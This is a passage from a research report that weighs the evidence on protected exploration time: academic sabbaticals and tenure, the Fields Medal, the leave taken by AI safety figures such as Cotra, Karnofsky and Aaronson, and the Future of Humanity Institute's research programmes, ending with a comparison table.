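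An organization would need patience and a fairly large group to learn much from counting papers in the top 1 percent. An ordinary scientist who publishes five papers a year can expect to write one such paper in 20 years. If freedom doubled the rate, it would still take ten years. With 73 investigators and several hundred scientists for comparison, the economists could detect a difference of that size. A small organization that frees three people for five years will probably see no great success whether or not the policy works.

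## Academic sabbaticals and tenure

Universities protect exploration through sabbaticals and tenure. A sabbatical frees an academic from teaching and administration for a term or more. Tenure is a permanent appointment that American professors can earn after several years on trial, so a failed project no longer puts their job at risk. Thousands of people have had one or both, which lets researchers study large groups instead of a few famous inventors. They have fairly good evidence that sabbaticals relieve stress for a while, but much less evidence that either arrangement improves research.

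### The terms of the leave

The word "sabbatical" comes from the sabbath and from a rule in Leviticus that farmers leave their fields fallow every seventh year. Goltz and Sotirin (2018), in *Summary of Research on Sabbatical Leaves*, trace the academic version to Harvard, which introduced it in 1880 to attract staff. Ioppolo, Wooding and colleagues (2023), in *How academic sabbaticals are used and how they contribute to research*, report that Cambridge first granted research travel in 1919. Early travelers went abroad to watch astronomical events or examine archaeological sites, and later ones to visit advanced laboratories.

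Goltz and Sotirin describe a comparison of seven American universities whose sabbatical terms were typical. Academics could apply after six years of full-time service. Most of the universities offered one semester at full salary or two at 50 to 60 percent, and most required the academic to stay for at least a year afterwards. All seven wanted a report of one to five pages, which department chairs and deans rarely scrutinized until the same person applied again. UC Davis' *Sabbaticals and Leaves* calls for a report appraising the actual results against the expected ones, and the college will not approve another sabbatical until it has that report.

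Universities differ on what sabbaticals are for. In a review of policies at 75 colleges and universities, several policies mentioned "renewal", while others prohibited academics from using the time to rest. At Cambridge, the head of department and a faculty board must approve each sabbatical, but they generally don't assess the plan, so academics can mostly do what they like.

Cambridge academics earn one term of leave in every seven, or about 14 percent of their time. This is almost the same share as 3M's 15 percent rule, but the leave comes in unbroken blocks of one to three terms, and someone else has to do their teaching. Many clinical academics at Cambridge do not take their sabbaticals because they cannot easily find anyone to cover their clinical work.

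### What happens to stress

In *Sabbatical Leave*, Davidson, Eden and colleagues (2010) followed academics at ten universities in Israel, New Zealand and the United States who went on leave between 2000 and 2002. They matched each one with a colleague of the same rank, seniority, sex and department who was not on leave that year. Both filled in questionnaires about a month before the end of the semester preceding the leave, in the middle of the leave, and in the middle of the semester after it, and 129 pairs completed all three.

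The questionnaires measured work stress, burnout (as emotional exhaustion), positive feelings such as enthusiasm, and life satisfaction. They also covered what psychologists call resources, including energy, free time, professional knowledge and support from others, and whether people had recently gained or lost any. The table shows the average scores for the four measures of well-being. Lower scores are better for stress and burnout, and higher scores are better for positive feelings and life satisfaction.

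| Measure | On leave: before, during, after | Colleagues: before, during, after |
|---|---|---|
| Work stress | 2.78, 1.90, 2.60 | 2.75, 2.76, 2.82 |
| Burnout | 2.36, 1.28, 2.17 | 2.30, 2.27, 2.23 |
| Positive feelings | 3.38, 3.63, 3.30 | 3.24, 3.25, 3.27 |
| Life satisfaction | 3.66, 3.85, 3.62 | 3.49, 3.42, 3.35 |

People on leave improved on every measure, while the colleagues they were paired with hardly changed. The leave almost certainly caused most of the improvement, because it's hard to think of anything else that would have helped one member of each pair and not the other at the same time.

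By the middle of the first semester back, about four-fifths of the improvement in stress and burnout had disappeared. Stress was still slightly lower than before the leave. Burnout was also lower, but in the matched pairs the difference was too small to rule out chance. The difference did appear in a larger group of about 240 people on leave, which had no comparison group. Positive feelings and life satisfaction had returned to their pre-leave levels. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leave protected people from the decline in life satisfaction seen among colleagues who stayed, but the two groups' changes over the whole period did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

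The study has only one measurement after the sabbatical, so it cannot show whether the benefit disappeared within a week or over two months. Participants knew the study was about sabbaticals, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers approached 819 academics on leave, but only 129 of them ended up in the matched comparison.

### Who recovered most

People who detached themselves from their usual work, by doing different things, having little contact with their home department and not thinking about it much, recovered more. People who felt in control of their time also improved more. Burnout fell from 2.41 to 0.95 during the leave among those with above-average control, and from 2.56 to 1.75 among the rest. Positive feelings increased only among those who rated the leave highly for meeting interesting people, catching up with their field, working with colleagues and developing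 new ideas.

Davidson and colleagues sensibly conclude that managers should leave people alone while they are away, but their evidence for a lasting benefit from detachment is weaker than it looks. The more detached half started with higher stress, 2.83 against 2.67, and both halves averaged 2.59 after they came back. The detached academics improved more over the whole period partly because they started out worse off. The researchers also measured detachment and control only once, in the middle of the leave, and people who already felt better may have found it easier to forget the office and may have felt more in control.

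Academics who went abroad gained more resources during the leave than those who stayed in their home country, but they reported greater losses after returning than before they left. The study's summary lists time abroad among the things that enhance well-being, but according to its discussion, it is premature to say that a sabbatical abroad is better.

Goltz and Sotirin write that the people studied by Davidson and colleagues also reported performing better after their leave. Davidson and colleagues did not measure performance, but they expected it to improve because other studies had found that academics believe it does.

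### New ideas and missing publications

The Cambridge study looked at research rather than recovery. Ioppolo and colleagues interviewed 24 academics and eight administrators, then analyzed the university's records of sabbaticals and publications from 2010 to 2019.

The academics valued uninterrupted time above everything else. During term, teaching and meetings left them an hour or two at a time, which was enough to continue a project but not to begin one in an unfamiliar field. One researcher used a sabbatical to learn enough about intellectual property to bring its concepts into anthropology. Another, who already had a grant for equipment but needed time to set up a laboratory, moved from field observation to laboratory experiments. Others worked with collaborators abroad or pursued theoretical questions that outside funders did not want to pay for.

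A historian of science used a sabbatical and a fellowship, 18 months in total, to prepare a project on the records of the Board of Longitude, a subject the historian had never worked on before. The preparation led to a five-year grant, and the digitized records became one of the most visited parts of Cambridge's digital library. The project plausibly could not have started in spare hours, although the fellowship deserves some of the credit.

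Not everyone used their sabbatical to explore. One academic wrote a popular book about an established research program, and another, not yet eligible, planned to write up old results. A third said administrative work had made research during term impossible and described sabbaticals as "lifebelts rather than flight". If that is common, professors spend much of their leave on research that their ordinary job was supposed to include.

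The interviews probably give a favorable picture. Six of the 24 academics had won research prizes. The researchers drew the other 18 at random from a list weighted toward highly cited, highly rated or otherwise influential publications, which was unlikely to include academics who had spent a year on an idea that led nowhere. Of the 38 people they approached from that list, 20 did not take part.

The records covered 2,362 sabbaticals, taken by 1,319 researchers who produced 61,113 publications over the decade. Ioppolo and colleagues found no increase in publications per person in the years just after a sabbatical. Total publications were higher in those years because Cambridge academics often take another sabbatical within a few years, so the records contain many more people in their first year after a leave than in their fifth. For example, if everyone published five papers a year regardless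 of leave, 1,000 people in their first year after a sabbatical would publish 5,000 papers, while 200 people in their fifth would publish 1,000.

The database also assigned any publication without a known month to January 1. Because most sabbaticals start in October, this produced a false peak in publications a few months into the sabbatical. After excluding these publications from their monthly analysis, the researchers found a hint that academics issue more working papers (early versions of research) once a sabbatical begins. This would fit with academics starting new work, but the effect is small and working papers are uncommon.

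### How to read the null result

The Cambridge figures make it unlikely that sabbaticals regularly lead to several additional papers within a year or two, since the increase should have been visible in records of this size. The study does not support universities that justify sabbaticals by promising a quick rise in output.

A smaller or slower effect could easily have gone undetected. The researchers in the records published about 4.6 items a year on average. If each sabbatical led to one extra paper sometime in the next five years, annual output would rise by only 0.2 items, or about 4 percent. Random variation, leave funded by outside grants, and books that take a decade to write could all hide a change of that size.

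A count of publications also doesn't show whether a researcher changed subjects. The anthropologist may have published as many papers after learning about intellectual property as before, but on a more interesting question.

A more basic limit is that everyone in the publication analysis took sabbaticals, and the researchers compared output soon after a leave with output long after one. If academics need regular leave to keep doing research at all, as the "lifebelts" remark suggests, leave will raise output in every year and the comparison will show no effect. Detecting that effect would require a comparison with similar academics who had no leave. One of the seven American universities usually turned down about half of its sabbatical applicants, and those it rejected would be a reasonable group to start with.

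None of this is evidence that the hidden benefit exists, and other attempts to find one have also been discouraging. Goltz and Sotirin cite a study at the University of Alabama in which academics believed that sabbaticals had improved their teaching and scholarship, but objective measures did not confirm it. In another study, of 15 social scientists, student evaluations did not improve after the leave, and the only significant change was a fall in student satisfaction. Both studies were small, but people who have just had a paid term away have a reason to speak well of it, so their opinion shouldn't settle the question.

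### Recovery and discovery are different results

Outside universities, people on leave have more freedom to use the time unproductively. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Transformative Potential of Sabbaticals* summarizes interviews with 50 professionals, part of a study by the management researcher Kira Schabram and her colleagues. Nearly all had taken at least ten weeks off. They described three activities: recovery, exploration and practice. Exploration in this study means travel and new experiences, which is broader than its meaning in research work. Practice means work outside one's normal job, such as writing a book or trying a new career.

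Thirteen people alternated between recovery and practice, and most of them went back to their old positions feeling more confident. Fourteen alternated between recovery and travel or adventure. They commonly stayed in the same career but looked for a job that suited them better. The other 23 did all three, and changed most. Many of them had left toxic workplaces and showed symptoms of burnout. At first they wanted only to sleep, watch television or stay with their families, and they became curious about other things once they felt better.

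This order matters to anyone planning a sabbatical, whether in a university, a company or an AI safety organization. An exhausted researcher may need most of a three-month leave to recover, so a funder who expects a new research direction at the end may be disappointed even if the researcher has recovered. Schabram's interviewees wanted to forget about work completely while recovering, but threw themselves into projects during periods of practice. Davidson and colleagues likewise found the most relief among people who did something unlike their usual job, whereas many of the Cambridge academics wanted to do more of the part of their job they liked best.

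A sabbatical can bring both recovery and discovery. The academics in Davidson's study who reported developing new ideas and meeting interesting people also felt better than the rest. But Davidson's team did not count discoveries and the Cambridge team did not measure stress, so neither study can show whether the people who recovered best also did the best research.

Schabram's study has limits similar to those of the Cambridge interviews. Participants described their own lives from memory, and there was no comparison group. According to the article, people tended to change less if they planned or limited their leave more. They may have had less need to change, since the people who changed most had often left in distress.

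In HRD's *Give your employees a sabbatical. The ROI will surprise you*, Schabram says the deeper benefits begin at about six months, although most employees first ask for three. She says no evidence supports the traditional seven-year wait. She also says employees who resign after a sabbatical "would have quit anyway". This may be true of many of them, especially those already burned out, but her interviews included no burned-out people who stayed at work, so they cannot show how many would have left without a sabbatical. Schabram is head of research at The Sabbatical Project, whose founder, DJ DiDonna, worked on the study with her and argues that companies should offer more sabbaticals.

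### Who gets leave

The people who most need a sabbatical often cannot take one. WorldatWork's *Sabbaticals Are a Valuable Recruiting, Retention Perk for Some Employers* reports a 2022 survey of 455 employers by the consultancy WTW, in which 15 percent offered some kind of sabbatical. Of these, 54 percent paid nothing and 30 percent paid full salary, so fewer than one in twenty of the employers surveyed offered the fully paid leave that a tenured professor would recognize as a sabbatical. Most of the professionals in Schabram's study took unpaid leave, which they could afford because they had savings or earned money while away. They knew that most of their subordinates could not do the same.

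At Cambridge, only permanent or tenure-track academics can take sabbaticals, which excludes postdoctoral researchers, though they do much of the research and some of the teaching. Goltz and Sotirin describe a study at a research university in New Zealand, where women reported more trouble than men with gatekeeping by their superiors and took fewer and shorter sabbaticals. Part-time and fixed-term staff often had no access to sabbaticals. Children, a partner's job and the need to arrange cover also kept people from taking leave.

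Unequal access to sabbaticals also limits the evidence about them. The academics in Davidson's study were 56 years old on average, and 94 percent of those on leave had tenure. National data on American faculty suggest that universities give sabbaticals more often to reward past achievement than to help people develop. The research therefore provides little evidence about how a 28-year-old on a temporary contract would use six free months. Such a person may have more new ideas, or may spend the time looking for the next job.

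### Five years before tenure and five years after

Tenure offers security for the rest of a career rather than a few months of free time. Assistant professors usually have several years to build a record before the university either promotes them or lets them go. Supporters have long argued that professors who get tenure can then take risks. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, comparing each person's papers from the five years before tenure with those from the five years after.

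Publication rates rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. Afterward, they stayed close to the peak in biology, chemistry and other fields organized around laboratories, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, where people mostly work alone or in small teams.

Tripodi and colleagues do not establish why, but the way laboratories work may explain it. A tenured biologist usually has grants, doctoral students and postdocs, and can put a student on a new question while the rest of the group continues with the old one. The students also need papers for their own careers. A mathematician who wants to enter a new area has to learn it themselves, and nobody continues the old work in the meantime.

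The researchers checked whether professors changed direction by mapping each person's papers as a network, linking two papers if they cited some of the same sources. They counted each dense cluster of papers as one topic. About two-thirds of the professors worked on at least one new topic after tenure, and about a third dropped at least one old topic. Hardly anyone gave up all their earlier topics. The professors seem to have added exploration to their existing work, as 3M and Google hoped their employees would, but the professors could decide how much time to spend on it.

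The researchers also measured how unusual each paper was for science as a whole, since a topic that is new to a professor may be familiar to everyone else. For every pair of journals in a paper's references, they compared how often other papers cited the two together with how often this would happen by chance. A genetics journal and a music journal, for example, would be a rare pair. A paper counted as novel if its most unusual pairs, measured at the tenth percentile of its list, were rarer than chance would produce. The share of novel papers rose after tenure. This is a reasonable measure of unusual combinations, but it would not count a daring experiment as novel if the paper cited only ordinary sources.

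The share of "hit" papers, those among the 5 percent most cited in their subfield for the year, fell after tenure. The number of hits per professor generally fell too, so the lower share does not just reflect more ordinary papers. Professors were also more likely to have published their most cited paper of the period before tenure than after it.

### Did tenure cause the change?

These results, more unusual work and fewer successes, are consistent with the idea that security encourages people to take risks. But exploration alone doesn't explain the decline. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure, papers on new topics became hits more often than post-tenure papers on old topics, though less often than pre-tenure papers on those old topics. The old topics may have been running out of good questions, in which case moving on was wise. However, the comparison is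 biased toward exploration because the data exclude new topics that failed before producing a paper.

Selection could also explain part of the decline. Everyone in the study had won tenure, and a highly cited paper helps to win it. If 20 of 100 equally able assistant professors happen to write one, and their universities promote mostly those 20, the promoted group will have an excellent record before tenure and an ordinary one afterwards, even if nobody changes how they work.

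The researchers also compared their sample with people who had graduated from similar doctoral programs in the same years but had moved to Europe, joined government laboratories or not received tenure. Publication rates in these groups changed smoothly. Among the professors, they changed sharply at tenure, whether it came six years after the doctorate or 14. The tenure system therefore probably shapes how much people publish and when. But the change could come from the deadline before tenure as much as from the freedom after it, since a deadline gives people a reason to publish as much as they can beforehand.

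The evidence that tenure causes exploration is weaker. Novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break at tenure, and researchers' interests may broaden with age, experience and better funding regardless of tenure. Tripodi and colleagues say their findings are correlational. Randomly assigning tenure would be a stronger test, but universities are unlikely to do it.

The pattern also differs from that of the Howard Hughes investigators, whose share of great successes rose. Unlike their appointments, tenure by itself brings no research budget and removes the most important review. These differences may help explain the contrast, but the two studies also define success differently and cover different people.

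### Freedom after a Fields Medal

Mathematics provides a closer comparison between people who suddenly gained freedom and people who did not. The Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, goes to people no older than 40. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared the winners with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. Both groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. After that, the winners published less and began to study unfamiliar topics.

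The Week's *How winning awards can drag down productivity* reports that changing topics explained about half of the decline in medalists' productivity, because learning a new area takes time. The other half could have several causes, such as more invitations and administrative work, or no longer feeling the need to prove anything. These effects have nothing to do with exploration, but they come with success and security, so an employer who offers security may get them too.

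Age alone cannot explain the difference, since the contenders were getting older too. But the committee did not choose at random, and it may have picked people who had just finished their greatest work and were ready for something else. Mathematics was also one of the fields in which Tripodi and colleagues found that output fell after tenure.

In *Is There a Curse of the Fields Medal?*, Kollár (2015) asked, partly as a joke, how worried young mathematicians should be. Publishing fewer papers is not much of a curse if a medalist's new work is good. René Thom won the medal for work in differential topology and later helped develop catastrophe theory, for which he may be better known. Thom is an exceptional case, and paper counts cannot show how many other medalists found something as important in their new fields.

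## Leave and open-ended research in AI safety

People have used leave both to recover from AI safety work and to try it for the first time. Ajeya Cotra spent four months away from her job in AI safety grantmaking. Holden Karnofsky stepped back from running the organization where she worked to explore safety standards, and Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, went to do safety research at OpenAI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University made open-ended research its staff's regular job.

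These cases are few, and nearly all the evidence comes from the people who took the leave or worked at the institute. None has a comparison group like the matched colleagues in Davidson's study of academics. But these people explain in some detail why they left their usual work and what they did next, which surveys of professors rarely cover.

### Ajeya Cotra's four months off

Cotra joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, in 2016. For more than six years she made no grants and instead wrote long research reports on questions such as how soon AI might transform the world. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them, she made roughly 50 emergency grants in about six weeks. She told this story to Rob Wiblin on The 80,000 Hours Podcast.

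In late 2023 she took charge of the organization's grants for technical AI safety research. Before funding a line of research, she wanted to work out how it could help prevent a disaster. This approach was slow, and the leadership had some doubts but let her try it. Her main project was a detailed call for tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which led to $25 million in grants. But she felt alone with the plan because nobody senior had the time or background to debate it with her. She also struggled to hire and manage people for a program she had not yet fully defined.

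She stopped work in September 2024, after working full time for eight years. (The podcast came out in early 2026, but they recorded it in 2025, so "September last year" means 2024.) Her four months off were about 4 percent of a little over eight years, compared with the 14 percent that Cambridge academics earn as leave. She did not tell Wiblin whether Open Philanthropy paid her while she was away.

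Cotra started a new group house and took up exercise, a habit she later lost. She spent a lot of time thinking about why the job had been so hard. She also helped with the first edition of The Curve, a conference for AI skeptics and people worried about AI safety, and did more for it than a full-time job would have allowed. She did some writing, most of which she has not published.

Judged by its publications, the leave was a failure. Its main benefit was a better idea of which jobs suit her. She realized that she likes advising the people at the center of an organization and does badly when she has to run something like a small company within it. She also wants to investigate questions thoroughly, which grantmakers seldom have time to do.

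Near the end of her leave, Cotra planned to start a newsletter and write independently. She changed her mind because Open Philanthropy was looking for a new director for its work on global catastrophic risks, and she thought the new director could use help from someone who wasn't running a team. She spent most of 2025 advising Emily Oehlsen, who got the job. Cotra said she was working more than she had just before the leave, but that it felt less hard.

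Cotra's relief seems to have lasted longer than that of the academics in Davidson's study, but they went back to the same jobs, whereas she had a new role and a manager she worked well with. She told Wiblin that "the literal person you're reporting to" matters a great deal. A change of manager might have helped her almost as much without any leave.

The leave probably kept her at Open Philanthropy for a while. She said the obvious alternative was to resign, and she was glad she hadn't. If the leave did keep her there, the organization got most of a year of her work in exchange for four months of leave. Luck played a part, since she might have left anyway if the director's job had not been vacant.

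She later moved to METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own. By 2026 she was publishing regularly and publicly correcting herself. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) mentions an article she posted in March, reporting that AI was already starting to meet predictions she had made in January. It is unclear how much of this later work resulted from her four months off, but the break may have helped her see that she wanted a research job.

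### Holden Karnofsky's trial of a new career

Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, published that February, that he would be away from March 8 for about three months, possibly longer. He had cofounded Open Philanthropy and was running it with Alexander Berger. He wanted to explore working directly on AI safety, and the first of his several ideas was safety standards. AI companies would commit in writing not to build or deploy systems that posed too much risk, and systematic tests would determine whether a system did. Companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might do so later.

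Karnofsky remained an Open Philanthropy employee for at least the start of his leave, and Berger ran the organization alone. Karnofsky said in advance that he might end up working on AI safety full time, in which case he would join or start another organization. Cotra had taken leave mainly to rest, whereas Karnofsky was testing a new career while he could still return to his old one.

Holden Karnofsky never went back to running Open Philanthropy. Berger (2024) wrote in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* that Karnofsky had helped run it through July 2023. An Open Philanthropy newsletter (2024) lists his last position there as director of AI strategy. In April 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He planned to continue the previous year's work by studying which AI capabilities could make a global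 catastrophe more likely, how to notice them early and how to handle them safely.

The three-month leave therefore led to at least a year of work in a new direction. But Karnofsky might well have made the change without it. He wrote in his announcement that he had always wanted to build organizations and then move on, and that he and his colleagues had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could manage without him. The leave probably affected when he moved, and perhaps what he chose to work on, more than whether he moved.

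Karnofsky's leave also made work harder for Cotra. As her manager, he had wanted the deep research she liked doing and spent hours arguing with her about it. The leaders who remained had less time and knew less about AI. Berger could take over Karnofsky's executive decisions, but by Cotra's account nobody took over those arguments. Karnofsky's exploration thus contributed to Cotra's need for a break. An organization that counts only the salary of the person on leave will miss this kind of effect on colleagues.

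### Scott Aaronson's two years at OpenAI

When he announced his leave, Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, expected to spend one year on AI safety and then return full time to teaching and quantum research. He planned to work mostly from home in Texas, for family reasons, and to keep 30 percent of his time for his quantum research center and his students. OpenAI presumably paid for most of his remaining time. The leave lasted two years.

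Filan (2023) interviewed him during the leave, when he was a visiting scientist working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. His best-known project there was a way to watermark text written by a language model. The watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but a program with a secret key can detect.

Suppose that at 100 points in an essay, a model considers two words equally good, and the key favors one word in each pair. A person who doesn't know the key would choose the favored word about 50 times. A model that followed the key would choose it all 100 times, which could hardly happen by accident. The essay would read just as well. A teacher could then check whether a student had copied an essay from the model, unless the student had reworded most of it.

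Developing the watermarking method was easier than getting it deployed. In May 2024, near the end of his leave, Aaronson (2024) wrote that he ought to spend his remaining months on work such as "shepherding watermarking toward deployment". He was pleased that companies and legislators had recently become more interested, after what he called a long delay. So after nearly two years, OpenAI still had not deployed the watermark. It was also breaking up the Superalignment team, the safety group he belonged to, because both of the team's leaders had resigned.

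A visiting researcher who invents a watermark depends on the company to add it to its products. Art Fry could keep working on the Post-it note until 3M launched it, but a visitor leaves on a set date, so someone else must want the project enough to finish it.

Aaronson did return to the University of Texas at Austin. The World Science Festival describes him as a professor there who spent two years as a guest researcher at OpenAI. According to UT Austin's *Scott Aaronson*, he and a former postdoc played a key part in a 2025 demonstration that used a quantum computer to generate and verify random numbers. Keeping 30 percent of his time for Texas must have made the return easier, though it also left him less time for safety research. In 2024 he wrote that he would certainly keep thinking about AI. His career changed less than Karnofsky's, but he still worked on AI safety for two years after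 establishing himself in another field.

### An institute built on free research

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of the institute, which Sandberg warns is biased and incomplete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, initially for three years, to study big questions about humanity's future. He wanted to protect researchers from ordinary academic pressures, such as pleasing a discipline or publishing on fashionable topics.

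At first the institute could not give its researchers much freedom. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it took on a European project about the ethics of human enhancement for the funding. The researchers delivered what the project required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about. Between November 2005 and July 2007, they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg suspects that a fair amount of this served the grants more than the institute's mission. Judging the institute by its number of papers could therefore suggest that it was doing best when its staff had the least freedom.

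*Superintelligence*, the most famous product of the Future of Humanity Institute, began as a chapter in another book. In 2009 Nick Bostrom started writing about existential risks, which are threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became its own book, which was a bestseller in 2014. While he was writing it, a study group at the institute discussed the drafts and wrote related papers, and the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers. A funder that had paid for a general book on existential risks might have told him to keep the AI chapter short.

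Bostrom was the director, however, so he didn't need anyone's permission, and his case is weak evidence of how a junior researcher with the same idea would have fared. The freedom let him pursue the dangers of AI fully, but he didn't find the subject through undirected browsing. He and his colleagues had been discussing it for years before 2009.

Sandberg's main lesson is that long-term funding with few restrictions on the topic is more valuable than a large sum. The institute's finances support this. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, but much of it was never spent because the philosophy faculty could process few new appointments and then stopped them altogether.

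John Pierce of Bell Labs thought that a research institute with no ties to practical work would be sterile. The Future of Humanity Institute had some ties, including one to the insurer Amlin, which asked it whether the whole insurance industry might fail at once because companies relied on the same imperfect models of catastrophes. The researchers worked on this for several years and produced a scoring system for the risk. Sandberg considers the work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute handed it over to another group. Unlike the telephone problems at Bell Labs, Amlin's problem led the researchers away from their main questions. Criticism from AI researchers was more useful. Many of them doubted that AI safety contained any real science, and the institute's staff responded by publishing at AI conferences, where experts could check the work.

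The institute liked to develop a neglected topic and then pass it on. Its AI governance program began in 2017, became its largest team, and left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The move was partly a success for this approach, but the team also wanted to get away from the faculty's restrictions.

### What the institute got wrong

At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. It held very few planning meetings and put little weight on hierarchy or procedure. Sandberg thinks this suited a small group, but that a larger one needed more structure, which the institute "somewhat failed" to develop.

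The institute's relations with Oxford were worse. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, the staff needed 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, and many of its junior researchers eventually left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

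Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, but he also admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how others at Oxford would take its messages. The faculty would no doubt tell the story differently, but even Sandberg counts the institute's disregard for academic politics among both the reasons for its success and its mistakes. Keeping researchers away from administration saved them time for years, but it may have left the institute with few allies in the faculty when it needed them.

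The institute also gave people less job security than its reputation suggests. Most contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30 percent of the people it hired. He argues that Oxford can hardly dismiss anyone, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual people. That is a reasonable argument about hiring, but a researcher who has two years and will probably need another job afterwards has a reason to write something that other employers will recognize. The Howard Hughes investigators faced less of this pressure.

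No one can say how much the same people would have achieved elsewhere. Sandberg quotes a member who thought that the "secret sauce" was rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that protection from other constraints helps only once those are in place. Bertels reached a similar conclusion about companies.

### Two years to find a question

In 2018 the institute launched its Research Scholars Programme for people early in their careers. Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021) explains that scholars got a full salary for two years to work out which questions were worth their time. The program suited people who were considering a doctorate or a first research job but could not decide among their ideas. The first group had 9 scholars out of about 150 applicants, and the second had 10 out of about 250, according to *What FHI’s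 Research Scholars Programme is like*.

Carina Prunkl, one of the first scholars, had written her doctorate on the philosophy of physics. She used the two years to move into AI ethics and then got a postdoctoral position in it at Oxford. She told Times Higher Education that it is hard to change direction after a doctorate. Unlike the Cambridge academics who moved into new fields on sabbatical, she had no permanent job to return to.

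About 11 of the first 19 scholars described the program for prospective applicants. One liked "the near-total freedom" most, and another said joining was the best career decision available at the time. But several struggled with the lack of structure, as the young Pierce had at Bell Labs.

One scholar at the institute had expected to cope because they had already done mathematical research with hardly any supervision. But in mathematics, a supervisor had suggested the theorem to prove, and it was always possible to tell whether a proof was correct. At the institute, the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often could not tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going too slowly. Beginners who choose both the question and the method have few ways to notice their mistakes.

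The program's managers gradually added structure. They introduced six-week projects, a major project in the second year, quarterly reviews and a board of advisers for each scholar. Scholars could also get coaching. But one scholar complained that the first year had so many talks and seminars that they interfered with research.

The project manager selected and lightly edited these comments for recruitment, and wrote that they probably weren't representative. The complaints are still believable, because a recruiter has little to gain from inventing them.

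### What became of the scholars

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists the plans of eight of the first ten scholars to leave. Three had jobs at the institute, one of them in its AI safety team. Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant to run a new research institute, and Ashwin Acharya was joining a think tank on emerging technology. Others went on to further study. These are good results, but admission was so competitive that the scholars would probably have found good positions anyway.

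The program's director, Owen Cotton-Barratt, understood this problem. In an online question session in 2020, he said that his team asked scholars what they would have done without the program and compared them with people who had narrowly missed joining. He had no plans at the time to publish the results, because the groups were so small that readers might identify individuals, but he liked the idea of publishing a summary once there was more data.

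He also described how the program might turn out to have failed. The scholars would seem to be doing fairly good work but would have done more without the program, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly motivating or because the institute's community was too inward-looking. One scholar's experience gave some sign of the second problem. The scholar gave fewer talks and went to fewer conferences than during two earlier years at another organization, and thought the program gave people little reason to look outside the institute.

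Cotton-Barratt designed the two-year program mainly for a future about 40 years away, and to a lesser degree for one about 15 years away. Two years is a small part of either period, but it could be most of the time left for someone with much shorter AI timelines.

He told Times Higher Education that two years was a "relatively extreme version" of the idea and that an ordinary engineering department could gain a lot from spending a week discussing its grander ambitions. The institute also tried a program of intermediate length. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* reports that 27 fellows, out of about 300 applicants, worked remotely for six weeks. Most had a mentor and a research project, but many also spent a lot of time exploring. The default project gave newcomers a starting point, which the research scholars had sometimes lacked.

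### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Other organizations continue some of the Future of Humanity Institute's work. In her interview, Cotra mentioned Forethought, a newer research organization, as the kind of place a funder might now pay to do work it would once have paid the institute to do. Forethought's page *Owen Cotton-Barratt* lists a series of articles he published there in 2026, several of them with Rose Hadshar, about how AI could affect what people know and how well they coordinate. Two of the topics are tools that help people understand their strategic situation and coordination technology that favors defense. These are broad topics of the sort the institute encouraged, but the list doesn't show how much of their time the authors could spend as they chose.

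Cotra explored in a more limited way before she joined METR. In 2025, while still at Open Philanthropy, she did a work trial at METR and also talked to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. She paid attention to the rhythm of the work and the people she would deal with every day. A trial like this lets a researcher try a new job before leaving the old one, as Karnofsky did on a larger scale, but it leaves little room to explore a new research question.

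Neither example shows what these organizations promise the rest of their staff. To learn whether they protect exploration as a matter of policy, an outsider would need to know their rules on leave and free time and how many people take either.

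## What the cases share and where they differ

Employers that promise similar amounts of protected time can differ widely in how much of it people take and in what it produces. The table compares the cases, and its attribution column gives an assessment of how good the evidence is that the result depended on the protected time.

| Case | Form of reserve | Uptake | Best-supported output | Attribution | Why it lasted or shrank |
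|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | Permission to use 15% of working time | Unknown | Early work on the Post-it note | Weak | Costs little; grants and sales targets support it |
| Google's 20% time | A fifth of the week, often on top of a full job | About 10% of staff | Google Suggest | Moderate for Suggest, weak for Gmail and AdSense | Survived as a rule, but deadlines and reviews discouraged use |
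| Google's Area 120 | Full-time work on ideas Google selected | Everyone selected | Tables and Byteboard | Untested | Google cut half its projects in 2022 and most remaining staff in 2023 |
| Bell Labs research department | About 500 people exploring nearly full time | Close to full | The transistor | Moderate; probably sped it up by some years | Lost its stable income after 1984 |
| US national laboratories (LDRD) | A 4.25% charge on other work | About 16% of positions at the weapons laboratories, mostly part time | Papers and patents | Weak | Congress authorizes it and sets a minimum at three laboratories |
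| Hughes investigators | Renewable five-year appointments | Everyone appointed | 96% more top papers than the comparison group | Fairly strong | A charity controls the money |
| Academic sabbaticals | A term or more every few years | Varies; many clinical academics go without | Less stress during the leave | Strong for stress, weak for research | Helps attract staff; others cover the teaching |
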